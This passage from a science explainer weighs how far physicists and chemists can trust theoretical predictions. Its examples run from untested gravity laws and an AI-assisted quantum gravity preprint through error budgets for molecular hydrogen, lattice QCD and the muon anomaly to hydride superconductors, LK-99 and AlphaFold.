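where r is the distance between two small masses and λ is 5 micrometres, a bit less than the width of a red blood cell.

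| Distance | Extra force under the rival law |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | Far too small to measure |
| 50 micrometres | 0.05% |
| 5 micrometres | 74% |

In 2020 a group at the University of Washington tested gravity between objects as little as 52 micrometres apart, and the results agreed with Newton's law. They would have agreed with the rival law too, because the experiment could not detect such a small difference between the two. At much shorter distances, electrical forces between the objects swamp gravity. Most physicists would favour Newton's law because it is simpler, and they would probably be right. But a computer can't determine which law is correct by deriving more consequences from either one.

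Physicists face a choice of this kind over whether gravity is a quantum force. Most expect that it is, since the other forces are. Oppenheim disagrees, and in *Postquantum gravity*, on his blog superposer, he describes a theory in which spacetime stays classical but interacts consistently with quantum matter. In 2017 two groups proposed an experiment that could help settle the question. It would put each of two tiny masses into a quantum superposition of two places and test whether gravity alone can entangle them, which an ordinary classical field could not do. The experiment is extremely hard because the gravity of such small objects is so weak.

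### How long a prediction can wait

Peter Higgs and several others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and CERN announced the particle's discovery in 2012. The theory did not predict the particle's mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range of masses with larger and larger colliders.

Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and the LIGO detectors first recorded one 99 years later, in 2015. A typical signal changes the length of LIGO's four-kilometre arms by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly 1/400 of the width of a proton. Computer simulations of colliding black holes helped physicists interpret the signal, but most of the delay was due to the lack of an instrument that could detect it.

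Both examples succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed SU(5), an elegant theory that united three of the four fundamental forces. It implied that protons very rarely decay. Physicists monitored huge tanks of water in the 1980s, saw no decays, and ruled out the simplest version of the theory.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a rigorous proof that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and of every force except gravity, has a "unified completion". The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (Not Even Wrong) that OpenAI's construction is an SU(5) theory without a Higgs field, so it can't describe the known particles. He argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (Not Even Wrong) that adding the field wouldn't help, because an SU(5) theory with a Higgs field disagrees with experiment.

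String theory has gone without experimental confirmation for about as long as SU(5). It replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, which avoids the infinities that appear when physicists treat gravity like the other forces. In the theory's simplest form, its differences from known physics appear at energies about a million billion times those of the Large Hadron Collider. The theory also has an enormous number of solutions, each describing a different possible universe, so it is hard to derive a prediction that an experiment could disprove.

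The physics blog 4 gravitons explains that most people who call themselves string theorists now study more general questions about the kinds of theories used in particle physics. Much of that work would still be useful if string theory were false. A funder can therefore expect new methods of calculation from string theorists, but should not count on a confirmed theory of gravity.

### Can a theory gain support without experiment?

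Richard Dawid, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can have good reason to trust a theory before experiments confirm it. He thought they had reason to trust string theory partly because they had looked hard for an alternative and not found one. He also pointed to the field's record, since the Standard Model had similar support before experiments confirmed it. His third reason was that string theory explains things its inventors weren't trying to explain. It began as a theory of the strong force and turned out to contain gravity.

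Failing to find an alternative theory supports the known one more strongly when the search was likely to find any alternative that existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that only one theory can fit the data, and a 50% chance that ten can, each equally likely to be true. The known theory then has a 55% chance of being right. If physicists search for a rival and find none, that chance rises to 85% if they had an 80% chance of finding one when rivals existed, but only to 57% if they had a 10% chance.

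So Dawid is right that a failed search for rival theories is evidence, and he, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proved a general version of this in 2015. But the evidence is strong only if physicists are good at thinking of rivals. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had already argued that they are not, because scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine the theories that later replaced their own. Vulcan is also a difficulty for Dawid, because in 1859 there was no convincing alternative to unseen matter near the Sun, and the same method had recently found Neptune.

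George Ellis and Joe Silk replied in *Nature* in 2014 that exempting theories from experimental tests would damage physics and the public's trust in it. Carlo Rovelli, a founder of loop quantum gravity, said physicists have always used arguments like Dawid's to decide what to work on, but objected that calling this "confirmation" makes a promising idea sound established. He also denied that string theory lacks alternatives, since loop quantum gravity is one. Dawid replies that he means confirmation in the technical sense of raising a probability, and that he still wants experiments.

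Rovelli's distinction seems the right one for a funder, who often has to back an idea before anyone can test it. AI might strengthen Dawid's argument, though for now it is adding candidate theories instead. If thousands of agents searched for a rival theory and found none, that would be better evidence than a few hundred people failing to find one, unless the agents had all learned the same blind spots from the same papers.

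### A quantum gravity preprint written with GPT‑6 Astra

The best-known of these candidates appeared on 25 November 2026, when *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran 2026) proposed a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, developed the calculations and proofs with GPT‑6 Astra over several months, using about 400 million tokens.

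The usual approach starts with a fixed spacetime and treats gravity as small quantum ripples on it, which leads to infinities at high energies. Chandrasekaran starts with a "causal diamond", the region a signal can visit on its way from one event to a later one. Its boundary is two cones traced out by light. General relativity constrains what can happen on these cones, so he first solves these constraints and keeps only the quantities that are free to vary. He then turns those quantities into quantum variables, without assuming a background spacetime. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds together and sums over the possible states of their shared boundary.

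He reports that an amplitude for creating and destroying a pair of gravitons is finite, although the usual expansion makes it infinite. He also recovers the standard formula, in which a black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, and a small correction that Ashoke Sen had derived by another method. At low energies the theory reproduces Einstein's equations with the first quantum corrections.

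A theory of quantum gravity should pass these checks, but they compare one calculation with another. The entropy formula, Sen's correction and Einstein's equations were also published before the work began, so matching them is a retrospective test.

Reactions were sharply divided. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Chandrasekaran on his confidence and courage, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was impressed that work that would once have taken years had taken a few months, and suggested waiting to see what the next 400 million tokens bring. Oppenheim wrote that the paper doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He has a rival theory to defend, but he also had Claude review the paper, and it listed more than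 ten problems. Woit called the paper useless nonsense and a publicity stunt. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complained that it contains no testable hypothesis and overlaps with earlier ideas. A July paper, *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (2026), had indeed taken a related approach, though only for small disturbances.

General relativity does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and a quantum version has to keep this property. A critic cited in iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) objects that the paper takes this property as an axiom without proving that a consistent theory can satisfy all its axioms. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* adds that one step in the argument about states inside the diamond is heuristic by the paper's own account, that the theory leaves out matter, and that nobody has checked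 the argument in Lean.

More mathematics could settle most of these objections, perhaps within months at the current pace. Even if every objection failed, Chandrasekaran would have a consistent theory of gravity without matter, but physicists would still lack the measurement needed to tell whether it is the right one. He seems to accept at least part of this, since Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) quotes him as saying that people have to judge whether a result is legitimate or relevant.

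### Deciding what to calculate

Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that choosing what to calculate takes most of the effort in his part of physics. He estimates that he is about 95% finished when he starts calculating. If that is literally true, an AI that made his calculations instant would speed up his research by only about 5%. Karch, by contrast, keeps agents running almost around the clock. The gain from AI evidently depends on how much of a physicist's time calculation used to take.

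Suvrat Raju, who helped lead TheoPhysEval, thinks AI has roughly reached the ceiling for well-defined calculations, and he doesn't plan a second version of the evaluation. But he and his colleagues find that agents are bad at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier, related one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The team presents this as their experience rather than a measured result, and the weakness may not last. In *Some Notes on AI*, a post on his blog Not Even Wrong, Peter Woit reports that the particle theorist David Kaplan expects AI agents to replace the best theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study within two or three years, though Woit doubts it.

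Even Kaplan's forecast wouldn't imply a confirmed theory of quantum gravity. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, Kevin Goldstein of Wits University in Johannesburg predicts that the world's best theoretical physicists will probably be machines within five years, but he still thinks a unified theory is very unlikely soon, mainly because experiments can't easily reach the energies involved. His colleague Vishnu Jejjala points to an earlier obstacle, which is that physicists don't yet know which principles the theory should start from.

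AI can still shorten the wait by working out where rival theories differ enough to measure. The physicist in Science 2.0 proposes that AI calculate the signal each theory predicts and the precision needed to detect it, then sort the tests by whether they need a laboratory bench, a telescope or an accelerator. He would be suspicious of any theory that could only be tested with an accelerator as wide as the Earth's orbit, unless someone found a clever indirect test.

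## Where the equations are known, estimate the error

Chemists rarely need to question their basic theory. Schrödinger's 1926 equation, with small corrections for relativity, describes the electrons in every molecule and crystal. Particle physicists have a similarly well-tested theory of quarks and gluons, quantum chromodynamics (QCD). A first-principles calculation starts from equations like these and fits nothing to measurements of the system being studied, so it can predict the properties of a molecule that nobody has made. Whether to rely on the result depends on the size of its error.

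### An error budget for hydrogen

The error has four sources. Le Verrier already faced two of them, uncertain inputs and omitted effects. The third is that theorists simplify the equations, for example by holding the heavy atomic nuclei still while the electrons move. The fourth is that computers solve the simplified equations only approximately, on a finite grid or with a finite number of random samples.

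Theorists can estimate each of these for the hydrogen molecule, H₂, which has only two electrons. Its dissociation energy is the energy needed to pull the two atoms apart. Spectroscopists measure it in inverse centimetres (cm⁻¹), and about 350 of these make one kilocalorie per mole, the accuracy that chemists usually aim for. *Relativistic corrections for the ground electronic state of molecular hydrogen* (2017) gives these contributions:

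| Contribution | Value (cm⁻¹) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger's equation for two electrons and two protons | 36,118.797746 | 0.00000005 |
| Relativity | −0.533121 | 0.000001 |
| Main correction from quantum electrodynamics | −0.1948 | 0.0002 |
| Smaller corrections of the same kind | −0.00195 | 0.00006 |
| Size of the proton | −0.00003 | very small |
| Total | 36,118.0678 | 0.0006 |
| Measurement from 2009 | 36,118.0696 | 0.0004 |

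The error in the total is larger than any of the errors above it because it also includes the 0.1% the theorists allowed for a simplification, which was to calculate the corrections with the nuclei held still. Even so, the calculation differed from the measurement by about two and a half times the combined error. *Dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule at 10⁻⁹ accuracy* (2018) reported a new measurement that also disagreed with theory, and the experimenters suspected the same simplification.

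They were probably right. *Dissociation Energy of Molecular Hydrogen Isotopologues* (2019) included the motion of the nuclei in the main corrections too, and the disagreement for H₂ went away. The theoretical error fell to 0.000026 cm⁻¹, most of it from one higher-order term that theorists had estimated from the hydrogen atom. In October 2026, *Ionization and Dissociation Energies of Molecular Hydrogen* (Doran, Roth and colleagues) reported a measured value of 36,118.0696646 cm⁻¹. It only just agrees with theory, and its error is less than a quarter of the theoretical one.

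### When a calculation corrected an experiment

Theorists are not always right to blame the experiment when it disagrees with their calculations. Doran and colleagues recount that in 1913 Niels Bohr extended his model of the atom to H₂ and calculated a dissociation energy of 60 kilocalories per mole. Irving Langmuir had measured about 131. Bohr answered that the accuracy of such an indirect measurement was hard to judge. The true value is 103, so Bohr's error was larger than Langmuir's. Bohr's equations were wrong, so solving them more carefully would not have helped.

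Half a century later theorists had the right equations. In 1960 Gerhard Herzberg and A. Monfils measured the dissociation energy as 36,113.0 cm⁻¹, with an error of 0.3, in apparent agreement with the best calculation at the time. Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz then included corrections for relativity and other small effects, and calculated 36,117.4. The gap was only one part in 8,000, but it was about 15 times the experimental error.

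The direction of the gap made it hard to blame the calculation. The theorists tried many wavefunctions (mathematical descriptions of where the electrons are likely to be) and kept the one with the lowest energy. No trial wavefunction can have a lower energy than the true one, so an imperfect one makes a molecule seem easier to pull apart than it is. But the calculated molecule was harder to pull apart than Herzberg had found, and a better wavefunction would have widened the gap. This limit doesn't apply to the corrections for relativity, but they were too small to explain the difference. Herzberg's group replaced its 3-metre spectrograph with a 10.5-metre one, and the new measurements agreed with theory.

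Herzberg had to revise another result in the same period. He had concluded around 1960, from the spectrum of the very reactive molecule methylene (CH₂), that its three atoms lie in a straight line. J. M. Foster and S. F. Boys calculated an angle of 129° in 1960, but few chemists trusted such calculations. In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer used a better wavefunction and got 135.1°. Magnetic measurements soon gave about 136°, and Herzberg reinterpreted his spectrum and agreed that the molecule was bent.

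Bender and Schaefer needed far less precision than the hydrogen work required. Straightening methylene takes about 5.5 kilocalories per mole, so a calculation with an error of two or three could still get the shape right. A user should therefore compare the error with the difference that matters for the question at hand. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold.

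### What accuracy costs

Methylene has eight electrons, and a typical drug molecule has a few hundred. A molecule's wavefunction depends on the positions of all its electrons at once, so an exact solution soon becomes impossible as the number of electrons grows. Chemists mostly use two kinds of approximation.

Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, which gives only the average number of electrons at each point in space. DFT would be exact if the exchange-correlation functional, the formula that converts the density into one part of the energy, were known. It isn't, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that simple functionals use only the density near each point, while more accurate "hybrid" functionals add some information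 from the wavefunction and require more computation.

Coupled cluster theory works with the wavefunction. It starts from one arrangement of the electrons in their orbitals, then adds the effects of electrons moving to other orbitals singly, in pairs and in threes. The most widely used version is CCSD(T).

| Method | How cost grows with the number of electrons, N | Cost of doubling the molecule |
|---|---|---|
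| DFT, simple functional | N³ | 8 times as much |
| DFT, hybrid functional | N⁴ or faster | At least 16 times as much |
| Coupled cluster, CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 128 times as much |
| Exact solution | Exponentially | About 3 billion times as much, from 10 electrons to 20 |

The last figure comes from counting the ways to place electrons in orbitals. With half the electrons in each spin, there are about 240 million ways to place 10 electrons in 20 orbitals and about 7 × 10¹⁷ ways to place 20 in 40. Coupled cluster takes much less computing, but its running time still grows quickly with the size of the molecule. If one molecule takes an hour, one four times as large takes nearly two years on the same computer.

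The methods also differ in how well a user can judge the error. With coupled cluster, a chemist can include larger groups of electrons and see whether the answer stops changing. DFT has no comparable series of improvements, and two respectable functionals may disagree. The user has to rely on how the functional has performed on similar molecules, much as with a learned predictor.

### Quarks on a grid

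QCD calculations have a proper error budget. In lattice QCD, physicists replace space and time with a grid of points, generate thousands of random configurations of the gluon field, and average over them. They repeat this on finer grids and extrapolate the results to zero spacing.

An early test was the mass of the B_c meson, a particle made of a bottom quark and a charm quark, one of them an antiquark. The CDF experiment at Fermilab discovered it in 1998 but measured its mass only roughly, as 6,400 MeV, give or take about 400. (Physicists give masses in units of energy.) In November 2004 three lattice collaborations posted a prediction of 6,304 ± 12 MeV, plus up to 18 more for leftover grid effects. *Mass of the B_c Meson in Three-Flavor Lattice QCD* justified calling this a prediction because its uncertainty was so much smaller than the experimental one.

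CDF was about to announce a precise measurement, and according to *The New Heavy Mesons* it arranged the timing so that the theorists could go first. *Predictions with Lattice QCD* gives the measurement as 6,287 ± 5 MeV, only slightly more than one standard error from the prediction. An older calculation, which left out the quark–antiquark pairs that constantly appear and vanish inside the particle, clearly disagreed with the measurement.

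The prediction looked less accurate once the measurement improved. *Observation of the Decay Bc±→J/ψπ± and Measurement of the Bc± Mass* (2007) reports 6,275.6 MeV, with an error of about 4. The prediction was 28 MeV too high, which is less than half a percent but more than twice the error the theorists had allowed in that direction. They had expected any leftover grid effects to raise the mass, but the measured mass was lower. An improved lattice value of 6,278 MeV, which *Precision measurement of the Bc+ meson mass* (2020) cites as the most accurate prediction, fits well, but it came after the mass was known.

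### The muon anomaly

Lattice QCD had a much larger effect on research into the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength depends on a number called g. In the simplest theory g is exactly 2, but particles that briefly appear around the muon raise it by about 0.1%. Physicists compare theory and experiment using half the excess, (g − 2)/2.

Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, list the contributions to the current theoretical value. In units of 10⁻¹¹ they are:

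| Source | Contribution | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| Strong force, vacuum polarization | 7,045 | 61 |
| Strong force, light-by-light scattering | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Total | 116,592,033 | 62 |

Vacuum polarization is the effect of short-lived quarks and gluons on the magnetic field around the muon. It makes up only 0.006% of the total but causes almost all of the error.

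Until recently theorists calculated the vacuum polarization from experiments that measured how often collisions between electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks. An exact formula converts one to the other. Predictions based on that value had disagreed with experiment since the measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory about twenty years ago. When Fermilab confirmed the Brookhaven result in 2021, the gap grew to 4.2 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 40,000 tries. Many physicists hoped that an undiscovered particle was responsible.

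Meanwhile, the Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal (BMW) collaboration had calculated the vacuum polarization directly from QCD. Its 2020 result was much larger than the value from collisions and nearly closed the gap with the muon experiments. The collaboration's error budget had five entries: too few random samples, too small a simulated box, too coarse a grid, uncertain quark masses and scale, and the small effects of the quarks' electric charges and of the mass difference between up and down quarks. In 2017 the largest source of error was the box, which was 6 femtometres across, only a few times the width of a proton. The physicists therefore ran extra simulations in an 11-femtometre box. This and other improvements cut the total error by a factor of 3.4 by 2020. A finer grid and a new analysis cut it by a further factor of 1.6 in 2024.

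For the 2024 version, BMW also multiplied its data by unknown random numbers and removed these factors only after finalising the analysis. Nobody could steer the answer towards the muon experiments' value, even unconsciously, so the result deserves nearly as much trust as a prediction made before the measurement. Two other lattice groups independently got values close to BMW's.

The collision data became less convincing at the same time. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) explain in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* that a new measurement by the CMD-3 experiment disagreed so badly with earlier ones that nobody could sensibly average the results. The theorists therefore adopted the lattice value. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), this raised the leading part of the vacuum polarization from 6,931 ± 40 to 7,132 ± 61.

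Fermilab released its final result in 2025. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) gives the world average as 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5, which is 38 ± 63 above the theoretical value, so there is no longer any sign of an anomaly. Stokes and colleagues get closer agreement by using collision data only at low energies, where the experiments agree, and lattice results for the rest.

An undiscovered particle could still have an effect too small to detect, because the theoretical error is about four times the experimental one. No one has explained why the collision experiments disagree. The lattice groups have given a good reason to distrust some of those measurements, but finding the mistake will probably take more work on the experiments.

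### Superconductors under pressure

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance below a critical temperature. In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. Light atoms vibrate fastest, so in 1968 the physicist Neil Ashcroft proposed that hydrogen squeezed into a metal would superconduct at a high temperature. In 2004 he suggested using hydrides, compounds rich in hydrogen, because their other atoms partly compress the hydrogen.

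To predict a new hydride superconductor, theorists first use DFT to search for the crystal structure with the lowest energy. They then calculate its vibrations and how strongly these affect the electrons. A standard formula gives the critical temperature:

Tc = (ω ÷ 1.2) × exp[−1.04(1 + λ) ÷ (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))]

Here ω is an average vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, λ is the strength of the coupling between vibrations and electrons, and μ represents the repulsion between electrons. Theorists usually assume that μ is between 0.10 and 0.15 instead of calculating it. With ω at 1,300 kelvin (K) and λ at 2, raising μ from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers Tc by 11%, from 187 K to 166 K. With ω at 800 K and λ at 0.8, the same change lowers Tc by almost a third, from 37 K to 26 K. Predictions are therefore less reliable when the coupling is weak.

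| Hydride | Predicted critical temperature | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| H₃S | About 205 K | 203 K at about 150 GPa |
| LaH₁₀ | 270–288 K at 200–210 GPa | 250–252 K at about 170 GPa |
| LaSc₂H₂₄ | 296 K at 250 GPa | Up to 298 K at 260 GPa |
| Mg₂RhH₆ | 45–60 K | Up to 29 K, at 53 GPa |
| Mg₂IrH₆ | 65–170 K at ordinary pressure | Not yet made as of August 2026 |

(A gigapascal, GPa, is about 10,000 atmospheres, and room temperature is about 298 K.)

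The near-perfect match for H₃S involved some luck. *Clathrate metal superhydrides under high-pressure conditions* recounts that theorists had predicted superconductivity at 80 K in ordinary hydrogen sulfide, H₂S, which prompted Mikhail Eremets' group to compress some. Samples prepared at room temperature unexpectedly superconducted at up to 203 K because the H₂S had turned into H₃S. Another team had independently predicted this compound, and *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure* (2019) notes that their paper came out shortly before the experimental one. X-ray measurements later confirmed the predicted structure.

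LaH₁₀ is a better example of theory leading experiment. Two teams had predicted critical temperatures of 288 K and 286 K, according to *First-principles study on the high-Tc superconductivity of Mg-Ti-H ternary hydrides* (2026). Experimenters then made the compound, and *Superconductivity at 250 K in lanthanum hydride under high pressures* (2018) reports the record in the table. The predictions were about 14% too high, though they were for somewhat higher pressures.

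The most striking recent success is LaSc₂H₂₄. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested their own earlier prediction and found superconductivity at room temperature. The spacing of the metal atoms was within about 1% of the calculated value. The calculation implied that the compound would be stable from 167 GPa, but about a dozen attempts to make it below 250 GPa failed. The samples were too small to test whether they expel magnetic fields, the other standard sign of a superconductor.

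At 260 GPa such a material has no practical use, so theorists have looked for hydrides that work at lower pressures, but their predictions for these have been less accurate. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Superconducting Hydride Mg2RhH6 Experimentally Achieved at Lower Pressure*, report making a compound that calculations had suggested might survive at ordinary pressure. It decomposed below 30 GPa, and its critical temperature was about half the predicted value. Missing hydrogen may explain part of the shortfall, since repeatedly heating one sample raised its critical temperature from 18 K to 29 K.

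Before anyone tried to make a related compound, Mg₂IrH₆, independent groups had predicted superconducting transition temperatures from 65 K to 170 K, depending on the details of the calculation (Hansen and Strobel, *Synthesis of Mg2IrH5*, 2024). That paper's experiment produced a compound with one hydrogen atom too few, and a later attempt, reported in *High-pressure stabilization of Mg2IrH7* (2026), produced one with too many. When several competent groups start from the same equations and their predictions differ this much, an outsider can treat the spread as a minimum estimate of the error.

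### Strongly correlated electrons

The materials that superconduct at the highest temperatures at ordinary pressure are copper oxides, and no calculation predicted them. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered the first one in 1986 by experimenting with oxides, while many theorists thought superconductivity much above 30 K was unlikely. By 1993 experimenters had found one that superconducts at 133 K. That record stood until 2026, when researchers in the United States squeezed the same material to nearly 30 GPa and kept it cold while quickly releasing the pressure. Charter 97's *Физики изобрели рекордный сверхпроводник, который не могли создать более 30 лет* (2026) reports that it then superconducted at 151 K at ordinary pressure.

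Theorists knew the equations for copper oxides as well as they did for hydrides. Copper oxides are difficult because their electrons are strongly correlated, meaning that the position of one depends so much on the positions of the others that a calculation can't replace those positions with an average. The hydrogen molecule is again the simplest example. When its two atoms are far apart, each has one electron. But the simplest calculation, in which each electron responds only to the average position of the other, gives a 50% chance that both electrons are on the same atom, however far apart the atoms are. The right answer is an equal mixture of two arrangements of the electrons, and standard coupled cluster starts from only one of them. It can still reach the right answer for two electrons, but it often fails when bonds break in molecules with more electrons, such as nitrogen (N₂).

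Each copper atom in a crystal of copper oxide has one unpaired electron. Two electrons on the same copper atom repel each other so strongly that each unpaired electron stays on its own atom, and the material is an insulator. A calculation based on averages instead implies that these electrons move freely, as in a metal. Standard DFT functionals wrongly predicted that the parent compound of the first copper-oxide superconductor is a metal. Superconductivity appears only after chemists add or remove some electrons, and physicists still argue about how it works.

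### LK-99

In July 2023 a team in South Korea announced that LK-99, a lead mineral with some of the lead replaced by copper, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Theorists published DFT calculations within days. *Origin of correlated isolated flat bands in copper-substituted lead phosphate apatite* (Griffin, 2023) found flat bands at the energy that matters for conduction, and noted that these are common in known high-temperature superconductors. In a flat band, an electron's energy hardly depends on its momentum, so electrons move slowly and interact strongly. *First-principles study on the electronic structure of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (x=0, 1)* (2023) also found a flat band, and suggested it might be connected with the reported superconductivity. Many people online took the calculations as confirmation.

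None of these calculations predicted a critical temperature. They showed that LK-99 had flat bands, as some superconductors do, but strongly correlated insulators can have them too. Dessau (2023), in *Pb-apatite framework as a generator of novel flat-band CuO based physics*, mentioned possible high-temperature superconductivity but warned that a slight distortion of the crystal might open an energy gap, which would stop the material from conducting.

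The choice of functional also mattered. *Comment on "Origin of correlated isolated flat bands"* (2023) compared the kind of DFT used in the early papers with a hybrid functional, which takes more computation, and found that the two gave qualitatively different electronic structures. For the mineral without copper, the non-hybrid functional underestimated the energy gap by almost 1.3 electronvolts, or about 30 kilocalories per mole. The half-filled flat band disappeared when the copper was at a different place in the crystal. The comment added that this alone did not rule out superconductivity.

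Laboratories settled the matter within weeks. They found that samples were insulating or semiconducting, that some half-levitated because they were ordinary magnets, and that copper sulfide impurities could explain a sudden drop in resistance. *Non-Fermi liquid to charge-transfer Mott insulator in flat bands* (2024) cites many of these experiments and treats the material as strongly correlated.

Strong correlation explains why the early calculations wrongly predicted that an insulator would be a metal. It doesn't justify inferring superconductivity from a flat band, and it has little to do with the failed predictions for magnesium hydrides, where theorists mostly misjudged which compounds would form and survive. A forecaster should be especially cautious with compounds of copper, nickel and other metals whose outer electrons stay close to their atoms, and with molecules whose bonds are breaking.

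### Learned functionals and force fields

Machine learning has made some of these calculations more accurate without requiring much more computation. Microsoft's Skala, described by Luise and colleagues, is a neural network that serves as the unknown functional in DFT. The team trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them calculated at the CCSD(T) level. The 2026 version's computing time still grows as N³, as it does for simple functionals.

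On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemistry problems, Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The best hybrid functional in the comparison has an error of 3.2, a good simple functional 5.6, and the popular B3LYP 6.4. The team removed the test molecules from the training data, except those with only one or two atoms, so these results are reasonable evidence that Skala works on new compounds.

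Skala is less reliable for strongly correlated molecules. In another test, of the energy needed to break 200 small molecules into atoms, its average error is 0.92 kilocalories per mole for the 183 that a single arrangement of electrons describes well and 1.23 for all 200, which implies an average of about 4.6 for the other 17. Skala's training set of such energies contained no strongly correlated molecules, and data for them are hard to produce because CCSD(T) isn't trustworthy there. On 16 problems in which approximate functionals let an electron repel itself, Skala's error is 12.7, worse than that of three hybrid functionals.

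A learned force field goes further and leaves out the electrons. It predicts the energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions, after training on millions of DFT calculations. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset, for example, contains more than 100 million. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so researchers can follow thousands of atoms over many steps or screen millions of crystals.

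Developers often report how closely a force field matches DFT, which leaves out the error in DFT itself. Meta used ωB97M-V, the hybrid functional with an error of 3.2 kilocalories per mole in the comparison above. Suppose a force field reproduced its energies to within 0.5 kilocalories per mole on the same problems. If the two errors were independent, the total would be √(3.2² + 0.5²), or about 3.2. Even a force field that matched the functional exactly would have an error of 3.2, so better accuracy has to come from better training data. For most small molecules, coupled cluster can supply that data with more computation. For copper oxides, no practical method does so reliably, and a force field trained on ordinary DFT would reproduce DFT's errors.

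## Where the equations cannot be solved, examine the data

A protein obeys the same quantum equations as a hydrogen molecule, but it has thousands of atoms, sits in water, and can take anything from microseconds to minutes to fold. Nobody can solve the equations for a system like that, and nobody has written down a complete set for a living cell. Researchers in these fields rely on predictors trained on past measurements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the clearest breakthroughs tend to come in fields with good data, not those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

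A learned predictor needs many measured examples, new cases that resemble them, and a clear score for measuring its improvement. Resemblance is the easiest of these to overlook because accuracy on familiar cases doesn't show how a model will do on unfamiliar ones, as with the network that forecast the paths of planets. Protein structures and weather records meet these needs well, but data on how cells respond to genetic changes do not yet meet them.

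### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from a gene, but to find the shape they traditionally had to grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it. Kohli (2026) writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that a single structure can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Trying every shape on a computer is impractical, because even if each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes.

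Google DeepMind's AlphaFold avoids solving the equations by using two kinds of data. The first is the sequences of related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often spoils the fit unless the other changes too. Suppose that positions 20 and 75 each carry a positive charge in half of 1,000 related sequences and a negative charge in the other half. If the two positions varied independently, about 250 sequences would have a positive charge at both. If none do, the two positions probably touch, because two positive charges that close together would repel each other.

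AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, keeps a table of what it has inferred about every pair of positions. It updates the table from the related sequences and makes the entries consistent. For example, if position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The last part of the network turns the table into three-dimensional coordinates, and AlphaFold 2 repeats the whole process several times to refine them.

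The other kind of data is solved structures, from which the network learned which shapes go with which patterns. DeepMind took these from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters have been filling since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. Replacing them would cost about $17 billion, based on a common estimate of $100,000 per structure on average. DeepMind got them for free, but researchers in a field without such an archive would have to pay for one before they could copy the method.

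Protein scientists also had an unusually good test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest have collected proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out, or are about to, but haven't published. Entrants get only the sequences and must submit their predictions before they can see the measured shapes. The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.) If those percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85.

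The best entrant's median score on the hardest proteins was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, which Kohli says was still not accurate enough to be useful. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on these proteins and 92.4 overall, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. Andrei Lupas's group at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology had tried for about ten years to determine the structure of one of the proteins. With AlphaFold's prediction, the group made sense of its X-ray data in half an hour.

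### How far to trust a confident prediction

DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, so users can see which parts of a prediction are likely to be wrong. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliable those scores are.

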